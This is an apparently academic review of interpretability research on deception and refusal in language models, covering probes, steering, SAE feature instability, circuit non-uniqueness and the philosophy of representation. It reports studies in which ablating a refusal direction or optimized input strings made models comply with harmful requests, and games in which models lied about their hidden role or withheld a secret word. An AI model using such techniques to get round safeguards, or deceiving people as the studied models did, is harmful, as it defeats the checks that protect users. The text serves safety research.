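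*J* also changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and one prompt's output depends only on the first while another's depends only on the second. Each prompt's *J* then has nonzero vectors in its null space, but the two null spaces share only the zero vector. Two vectors are interchangeable on every prompt only if their difference is in the null space of *J* for every prompt.

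A weaker version of the argument still holds, because different steering vectors can produce the same results on a limited set of measurements even if their full logits would differ. Suppose a researcher steers Llama on 100 prompts and records one politeness rating for each. For small pushes, each rating puts one constraint on the 4,096-dimensional vector, which leaves at least 3,996 dimensions in which the vector could change without affecting any rating.

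### Removing what a probe detects

In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, an early attempt to test by ablation whether a model uses what a probe detects. They used INLP to remove a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's activations and checked whether BERT became worse at predicting missing words. How accurately a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

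But a year later, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proved that INLP can remove the wrong feature. Removing the wrong feature could make BERT's predictions worse even if BERT didn't use the concept.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead removed the components that produce a probe's score. They used a transcoder, a second network that approximates part of the model's computation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a mean-difference probe's score and which to the model's most likely next token. They then separately removed the features that contributed only to the probe's score, only to the token, and to both. The table gives the average probe score in Gemma-2-2B after each removal and the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

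| Concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing the probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing the token-only features changed the next token on every prompt and left the toxicity score almost the same. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separable mechanisms to represent these concepts and to generate its output.

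This result is less surprising because the probe-only group was selected to exclude every feature that made a large contribution to the next token. Removing that group should therefore rarely change the token. If the model uses its representation of toxicity to choose a token, the features responsible would be in the shared group. Removing the shared group lowered the toxicity score even more and changed the token on 38% of prompts. Those features may affect the token for reasons unrelated to toxicity, so this doesn't show that the model uses its representation of toxicity either.

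Palit and colleagues measured behaviour only by the most likely next token, so they didn't count changes in the probabilities that left the same token on top, or changes later in the answer. Their evidence is also weakest for truthfulness, the concept closest to deception. Removing the truthfulness probe's probe-only features lowered its score by only 29% and changed the token on a quarter of prompts. On Llama-3.2-1B, that probe was only 55% accurate at the layer they tested. Their results still show that much of a probe's score can come from features whose removal leaves the next token unchanged, so a high score isn't evidence that the concept is influencing that token.

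### Interpretability illusions

Another intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Researchers can copy only the component along one direction and see whether the output changes to match the run it came from. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that this can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, even though it seems safer than adding an arbitrary vector because it keeps the change to a size that the model's own activations produce.

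Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records whether an answer is deceptive, but later layers respond only to the second coordinate, which is always 0. An honest answer is at (−1, 0) and a deceptive one at (1, 0). Copying the whole deceptive activation into the honest run changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays the same.

Now suppose we copy only the component along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by (2, 0), whose component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the honest activation gives (0, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate is now 1. The diagonal appears to carry the model's representation of deception, although the model never uses the first coordinate and, without this intervention, never changes the second.

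Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, and that the illusions seen in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure the problem without settling that dispute. They compare the effect of copying part of an activation with the effect of copying all of it. To a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the diagonal part changes the second coordinate by 1, and the remaining part, (1, −1), changes it by −1, for a total of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

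This happens often when researchers train a direction to have the desired effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one such direction moved the model's preference between the words "terrible" and "great" three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input instead of to have the largest possible effect. Inside the network, some trained directions had an effect at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction is closer to what the model uses, especially if researchers trained the direction to produce that effect.

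### One refusal direction or several?

The best-known claim that a single direction controls a behaviour comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating this direction at every layer and token made chat models comply with many harmful requests that they normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

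More than one direction can produce these two results. Suppose harmful requests lie at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0), and the model refuses when the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5. Ablating (1, 0) lowers the sum for a harmful request from 2 to 1, so the model complies. Adding (2, 0) to a harmless request raises the sum to 2, so the model refuses. The same is true of (0, 1) and every direction between the two, so all of these directions would pass both tests that Arditi and colleagues used.

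Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found sets like this in real models. They trained directions so that ablating them made the model answer harmful requests, adding them made it refuse harmless ones, and ablation left answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for cones, which contain every sum

*λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

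where the *b*s are orthogonal directions and no *λ* is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

Wollschläger and colleagues take the cones as evidence against a single refusal direction, but a cone shows only that many interventions work, which is compatible with one mechanism or several. In the example above, the directions between (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a two-dimensional cone even though the model relies on one sum and one threshold.

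They also found that orthogonal directions can affect each other. Ablating one refusal direction made later activations less aligned with another, because the layers in between combine information from both. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, under which ablating either direction must leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this criterion. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together made the model comply more often, and ablating four or more made it comply more often than ablating the mean difference did.

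This is stronger evidence for separate signals, but the signals could still feed into one decision. In the example, ablating the first coordinate leaves the second at 1, and ablating both lowers the sum further than ablating either alone. The directions also came from training that rewarded their effect on refusal, and such training can inflate effects.

To test whether input text can change the activations along one of these directions, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for strings that would reduce the activations' alignment with it. They found strings that reduced the alignment and made the model comply with 36% of harmful requests. However, the search also optimized for compliance directly, so the strings may have caused compliance in some other way.

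Steering and ablation can also lead to different conclusions about how many directions matter. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of unsafe requests and responses to incomplete questions. Most pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, although the style of the refusals differed.

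Ablation distinguished some of the refusal directions. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for unsafe requests, the models stopped refusing most such requests but still refused 30% to 50% of the requests in four other categories, such as incomplete questions. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. So some refusals depend on components that the direction for unsafe requests does not include, and steering alone would not have revealed this.

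The similar steering results may partly come from how Joad and colleagues computed the directions. They computed ten of the 11 by subtracting the same average activation for harmless prompts, so those ten share a component that points away from harmless prompts. If that average and the average for each category all differed from a common centre by independent amounts of equal size, the cosines between the directions would be 0.5 even if the categories had nothing else in common.

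### From refusal to deception

Interventions are harder to interpret for deception than for refusal, because a refusal is usually easy to recognise in the text. A model that gives more false answers after steering may have become deceptive, but it may also be playing a character, following an instruction to lie, or forgetting the facts. Researchers judging the effect of an intervention can therefore confuse the same properties that coincide in the probe's training data. The effect can also be small or have an unexpected sign, as when Ying and colleagues' general honesty direction slightly reduced Llama's preference for correct answers.

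With access to the weights, a researcher can calculate the gradient *r* directly instead of testing candidate directions one at a time. For a chosen output and prompt, *r* shows how small changes in the activation affect the output through the later layers, so the researcher can rule out a candidate that has no effect on that output. But the gradient doesn't identify which property of the text those changes represent. If two candidates have the same *r* · *v*, small pushes of equal size along them change the output equally, so the gradient can't distinguish them. A candidate that affects the output could also represent an instruction to lie rather than deception.

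## Do methods that find features without labels settle the matter?

Probes trained with labels can track any property that coincides with those labels. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations without labels. If this training always produced the same features, and one of them responded to deception, we would have a reason to prefer its direction over others that classify equally well.

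### How a sparse autoencoder finds and names features

An SAE rewrites each activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a version that first computes a value for every feature *i* and then rebuilds the activation:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

*ĥ* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

The direction *e*ᵢ reads the feature off the activation, and *d*ᵢ is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. The numbers *b*ᵢ and the vector *c* are learned constants. Training minimises the average of

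‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active features, so most features are 0 on any given token. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest feature values. Neither training objective depends on what the language model later does with the activation.

Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of its Claude 3 Sonnet model. The largest had about 34 million features, though roughly 65% of them never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance.

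After a method finds a feature, a researcher or a language model reads the texts on which it fires and proposes a description. For a few features, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating examples matched the description. This tests whether the concept is present when the feature fires. They found it harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. A lie detector has to meet this second condition too, by firing whenever there is a lie.

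Much of the talk of "deception features" goes back to Templeton and colleagues, who reported features related to lying, deception and power-seeking. They warned against reading too much into these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature that fired only on novels about con artists could reasonably be labeled "deception" and still not fire when the model lied.

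### Why sparsity might pick out one dictionary

Accurate reconstruction alone can't identify the features. Let the columns of a matrix *D* be the feature directions, and let *f* list their values. For any invertible matrix *M*,

*Df* = (*DM*)(*M*⁻¹*f*)

so the dictionary *DM* rebuilds every activation equally well. However, the new values *M*⁻¹*f* are usually not sparse.

Suppose some texts have activations at (1, 0) and others at (0, 1). A dictionary containing these two directions needs one feature per text, with a penalty of 1. A dictionary containing (2, −1) and (−1, 2), scaled to length 1, can also rebuild both points exactly, but it needs two features per text, with a penalty of 2.24. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the original directions.

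The argument fails if the two concepts always occur together. If every text is at either (1, 1) or (0, 0), the sparsity penalty at (1, 1) is 1.41 for one feature along the diagonal and 2 for two separate features, so the SAE merges them. Perfect aliasing can therefore occur without labels too. If evasive language always accompanied lying in the training texts, nothing in training would push an SAE to separate the two.

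*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard condition for a sparse description to be unique. It uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most *m* features. If two existed, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*m* directions that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out.

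This assumes that the dictionary is known. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem for the case where the SAE must also learn the dictionary. If reconstruction is perfect, the spark condition holds and the data are varied enough, any two dictionaries must be the same apart from the order and scale of their features. For *F* features with *k* active at a time, the theorem uses a set of

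*k* × C(*F*, *k*)²

activations, where C(*F*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *F*. With 16,384 features and *k* = 64, this is more than 10³⁶². Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real SAE is unique.

Song and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data made from 16 known features. TopK SAEs recovered directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

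### Different seeds, different features

Real activations give more mixed results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another and counted the pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both the reading and the rebuilding directions. This threshold is lenient because it allows angles of up to about 45 degrees.

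Two later experiments applied the same threshold only to the rebuilding directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and counted how many of the other SAEs contained each feature. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs for each of several values of *k*.

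| Experiment | Model | Features per SAE | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Found in a second SAE | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Found in a second SAE | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, *k* = 64 | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Found in at least 95% of the others | 52% |
| Lim, Dasari and colleagues, *k* = 64 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Found in both others | 64% |
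| Lim, Dasari and colleagues, *k* = 256 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Found in both others | 3% |

Paulo and Belrose also compared nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of these had good descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its closest partner in another SAE responded to fragments inside longer, often foreign words. A researcher who looked at only one SAE could therefore miss an interpretable feature or treat something specific to one training run as a fact about the model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

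Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's figure, because if 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though 30% of the features had no close match. However, Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while Song and colleagues found the reverse.

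The stable features, those that recur, seem to matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones.

Unstable features together span nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but the directions they learned within it differed from one SAE to the next. If deception occupied such a region in a real model, a claim about the region could hold across SAEs even though no claim about a single direction did.

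More training data makes features recur more consistently, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of features that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens, all on Gemma-2-2B. Only 2% of features closely matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE. So two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well with mostly different features, just as two different probes can be about equally accurate.

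Researchers can partly predict which of an SAE's features would recur if it were trained again, without retraining it. Lim, Dasari and colleagues did so with an AUROC of 0.87, using six measurements from one SAE. The best single predictor was how close a feature lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

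### Making dictionaries agree

Some methods try to make SAEs converge on the same dictionary. Archetypal SAEs build every feature from a fixed set of typical activations, and their developers reported much better agreement between runs. But *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that the compared runs had started from identical dictionaries. With different random starts on Pythia-160M, archetypal SAEs differed more between runs than ordinary TopK SAEs did, with an average cosine distance to the nearest feature of about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK.

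Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, so using stable features did not require a large loss of accuracy.

Even two SAEs with the same dictionary can disagree about which features are active. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, and each SAE may use two features at a time. An SAE can rebuild the activation (2, 1) exactly from (1, 0) and (0, 1), or from (1, 0) and the diagonal. If (0, 1) is labelled "deception", an SAE that uses the first pair detects deception in the text that produced this activation, and an SAE that uses the second pair doesn't.

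*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this can happen for some dictionaries at any level of reconstruction error. It also proves that two SAEs nearly agree on the dictionary and the active features if reconstruction is good, the data are dense enough, features that occur together point in clearly different directions, and features occur in varied combinations.

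Their modified SAEs came close to this on artificial data but not on Pythia-160M. Ordinary TopK SAEs with 40 active features shared about 23 of them on a typical token. Allowing features to take negative values raised the number shared to about 31. Adding a more powerful encoder, which had worked almost perfectly on artificial data, lowered it to about 22.

### Do features named "deception" respond to lies?

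DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested such features in a game of hidden teams. The prompt makes the model the secret leader of one team and describes several rounds of play. The other players then demand to know which team it is on, and lying gives it a chance to win. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

DeLeeuw and colleagues found that Gemma 2 features with names such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature on their list, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. On Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but the model kept lying about its role. Suppressing a banana feature with the same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

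The banana test shows that the tool could change what the model wrote, so the features' names are a poor guide to which ones control lying. But the evidence is preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models. It also doesn't rule out a deception feature with another name, or several redundant features that would have to be suppressed together.

In another experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the names and compared all the features on 149 prompts about insider trading. The overall patterns separated responses in which the model made the trade from refusals. But the features that differed most had names such as "financial trading transactions" and "securities market regulation", so they may distinguish trading from not trading rather than deception from honesty.

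Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had more success with steering. They applied transcoders, which Palit and colleagues used to trace probe scores, to Qwen3-4B. The system prompt told the model to keep a word secret, a user asked for the word, and withholding it counted as deception. They identified by hand 112 "deception features" that could flip the outcome. Suppressing the ten most common made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously withheld it.

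This experiment may be about confidentiality, since a model can refuse to reveal a word without lying. Its two most influential features are named "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information". Strengthening the ten features made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it. Suppressing the two main features always made the model reveal the word, but suppressing other pairs from the top ten also did so 46% of the time on average.

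A convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that the model represents a concept. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. The share of stable features fell sharply, however, so checking whether features recur revealed a problem that checking their descriptions missed.

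### Are SAE features better detectors than probes?

If an SAE had found the model's own unit for a concept, we might expect it to detect that concept especially well. Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for features in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish people and things the model has information about from those it doesn't. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.859 for a mean-difference probe and 0.887 for logistic regression. The gap between the feature and logistic regression was not statistically significant.

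Steering with that feature did not change how appropriately the model refused to answer. Ablating 200 features made the model less accurate on known entities, with incorrect answers rising from 62% to 77% and correct ones falling from 8% to 0%. This effect was much larger than that of ablating 200 random features, but it was the wrong kind of effect to show that these features govern whether the model recognises what it doesn't know.

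For lies, Moustafa and colleagues found that probes trained on SAE features of Gemma-2-27B performed about as well as probes trained on ordinary activations.

A more controlled test needs texts whose concepts are known in advance. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a grammar to generate sentences labeled for tense, active or passive voice, sentiment and subject area. The researchers could set how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then measured how closely the best single SAE feature, or a probe's score, followed each concept in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

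Probes did better than SAEs until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier usually needed about ten to reach its best accuracy. Steering the top feature for one concept often changed other concepts too. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend labelled methods when researchers already know what concept they want to find, but using labels brings back the ambiguity that SAEs were supposed to avoid.

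### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers can also try to explain the computation that produces a behaviour, rather than look for a feature. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour, and an interpretation is a description of what each part computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such an explanation is unique, using networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate.

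Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Detecting a lie is the same computation if one input records whether a statement is true and the other records whether the answer affirms it. A network could separately detect when a false statement is affirmed and when a true one is denied, then combine the results. It could also check that at least one input is 1 and then exclude the cases where both are.

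Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to assign each neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by replacing internal values and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total, so this kind of intervention didn't determine which algorithm the network used, or where.

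As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These totals probably exaggerate the variety of explanations, because many interpretations may differ only in the operation assigned to one neuron. XOR also has only four input combinations on which a wrong explanation could fail. Nobody can make such a count for a language model, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

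### What extra constraints assume

Méloux and colleagues discuss several requirements that could narrow the set, such as preferring the simplest circuit. This preference assumes the network has no unnecessary parts, but training can leave redundant copies of a signal, and later layers may use all of them. Simplicity also didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

A stricter requirement is that an explanation account for the whole network and justify leaving any component out. This would exclude a circuit that computes XOR on its own but has no influence when the other neurons are present. The requirement assumes some simple algorithm describes the whole network. In a large language model, a deception mechanism might describe only part of the computation, and only approximately, and perhaps no simple explanation would meet the requirement.

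Training a network on more tasks can also help. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations per operation fell as the number of operations rose to about four, but did not fall significantly after that. Adding tasks helps only if they make the network use its neurons more efficiently.

The sparsity requirement in SAEs assumes that the model itself builds each activation from a few separate features. Keeping only the features that recur across seeds assumes that they recur because of the model, but they could also recur because every run used the same data and type of SAE. In the earlier example where two concepts always occur together, every SAE would find the same merged feature.

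Researchers could also give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation predict and control behaviour. Several incompatible explanations could then be acceptable, as long as they say what they want to predict or control. Barez and colleagues take a similar view of SAEs, advising researchers to present the features as one valid approximate decomposition and to report how many of them recur across seeds.

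## What would make "the model has a deception feature" true?

"The model has a deception feature" can mean at least five different things, and the existence of many equally accurate detectors affects each one differently. For example, many detectors can all support a modest claim about the model, even if at most one of them could support a stronger claim.

| Claim | What it means | Effect of many equally accurate detectors |
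|---|---|---|
| Decodability | A linear probe can read deception off the activations | None |
| Single direction | One particular direction is the feature | They refute the argument from accuracy and weaken the claim |
| Small subspace | A few dimensions carry the feature | They weaken it only if some of them still work without those dimensions |
| Use | The model computes whether it is deceiving, and its later layers use the result | None, but they make it harder to test |
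| Reliability | A detector works well enough to rely on, whatever happens inside the model | None where they agree, but they weaken it where they disagree |

One accurate probe is enough to show that deception can be decoded from the model's activations, and a second can only confirm it. Accuracy gives weaker support to the claim that a particular direction is the deception feature, because it supports every equally accurate direction to the same degree. If 20 directions tie, at most one of them is the feature, and no other evidence favours any of them, the chance that a given one is the feature is at most 5%. The claim could still be true, but it needs evidence other than accuracy.

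The subspace claim depends on what "carry" means. It could mean that removing a few dimensions stops linear probes from learning to separate the classes. This version is too easy to satisfy because, by the erasure theorem, removing one suitable direction always does this for two classes. A more interesting version is that removing the same few dimensions disables probes for every kind of lie, including on new data. Detectors that point in very different directions don't refute that version if they all fail after the removal.

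The number of accurate detectors is no evidence about what later layers do, so it neither supports nor weakens the use claim. The reliability claim depends on how the detectors behave on new cases, not on how the model works. Whenever two detectors disagree about whether an answer is deceptive, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10% of new cases, their error rates must add up to at least 10%, so at least one of them is wrong on 5% or more. A researcher can work out this minimum without labels, but needs labels to find out which detector is worse.

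### What is represented and what carries it

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for something in the input it receives. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on philosophy for interpretability researchers, collects examples. Olah and colleagues (2020) used the first sense when they wrote that weights connect features. Elhage and colleagues (2022) used the second when they gave the colour red and a dog's snout as examples of features.

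*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the philosophical distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the part of a system that carries information, and the content is what that information is about. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content.

The claim that a model has a deception feature can be wrong about the vehicle, which is the direction that does the representing, or about the content, which is what that direction represents. We don't know which direction is the vehicle if two orthogonal probes score every text alike. Two probes may also agree on lies but disagree on role-play, in which case the content is unknown. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. For example, even if researchers proved that later layers read only the first coordinate of an activation,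 that coordinate could still stand for a lie, an instruction to lie or a dishonest character.

### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding presents these as elements that different philosophical theories share, not as a complete definition. She treats the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs as what represents the property, so activations can meet all three criteria for a property that has no direction of its own.

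A probe can show that the first criterion holds. If *Z* is the label and *h* the activation, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − *L*

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and *L* is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss. If half the examples are deceptive, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. This is the decodability claim in a more exact form.

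Harding would test whether the system uses information about the property by changing an activation so that it carries less of that information, then checking whether the system does its task worse. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so she treats probes as stand-ins for the ways they might do it, and requires the change to make the predictions of every accurate and plausible probe less certain. Which probes are plausible depends on the later layers, but researchers might, for example, consider only linear ones.

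This requirement guards against the misleading ablations described earlier, which remove one copy of the information and leave another for later layers to use. When many detectors are accurate, one is therefore not enough to test whether the model uses the information. Since no one can check every possible probe, Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

The change must also leave probes for other properties nearly unaffected, and the output must get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing information about whether the subject is singular changes these figures to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead produces "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the change has affected tense, so the result is not evidence about number.

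The third criterion is meant to explain a model's errors. Harding imagines that the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher can test this by changing the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving other properties alone. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the original activation misrepresented the word.

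It is harder to say what an error about deception would be. A model could misrepresent someone else's honesty, for instance by taking a sincere email for a scam. But suppose that later layers produce a lie whenever a certain variable is positive. The variable can hardly be wrong about whether the model will lie, because it causes the lie. It works more like an instruction than a description. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) distinguishes these two kinds of state and offers an account only of the descriptive kind. A direction that makes a model lie when researchers add it to the activations might therefore be important for safety without representing deception in the descriptive sense.

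Yetman also rejects the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, since errors in a representation don't always explain failures. A map that is right about Toronto's highways and wrong about everything else will still work for a driver who stays on the highways, and a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost.

### Standards for belief

Whether a model is lying depends on what it believes, so a claim about deception usually depends on a claim about belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards, all matters of degree, that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

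| Standard | What it requires | Can it separate equally accurate truth probes? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer | No, because the probes tie |
| Coherence | Rewording a statement doesn't change its score, and negating it reverses the score | Yes, if some probes handle rewording or negation better |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | Yes, if only some probes carry over |
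| Use | The model relies on the representation when choosing its output | Yes, if changing what some probes detect affects answers and changing what others detect doesn't |

Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, but they can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent set of beliefs can't assign a high probability to both. Roger's truth probes often classified a statement and its negation the same way, so they would do badly on a coherence test despite their accuracy. However, coherence alone is too weak a test, because properties other than truth can also be coherent, which is why CCS can find them.

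Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a prompt that asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief.

Testing whether a model uses a representation is generally harder, though, for belief than for something like grammatical number. If researchers change a subject from singular to plural, they know which verb form to expect. But the effect of changing a belief depends on what else guides the output. Deception also requires accurate beliefs as much as honesty does, so finding that a model uses a representation of truth would not show that it is honest.

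It also wouldn't show that the model represents deception. A model could use a record of which answer is true to choose the false one without anything inside it classifying the result as a lie, just as a person can speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

### "Deception", or "deception or role-play"?

Philosophers have long known that correlation doesn't settle what a mental state is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies Jerry Fodor's version of this problem, which he called the disjunction problem, to neural networks. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. The state correlates better with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog". If we go by correlation, then, we can't say that the state means "dog" and is mistaken about the horse, because under the better-correlated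 meaning it is never mistaken.

The same problem arises with deception detectors. If an internal state occurs both when the model lies and when it plays a dishonest character in a story, it might represent "deception", which would make its occurrence during the story an error, or "deception or role-play", which would make both occurrences correct. A researcher who counts the story as a false positive has already assumed the first interpretation.

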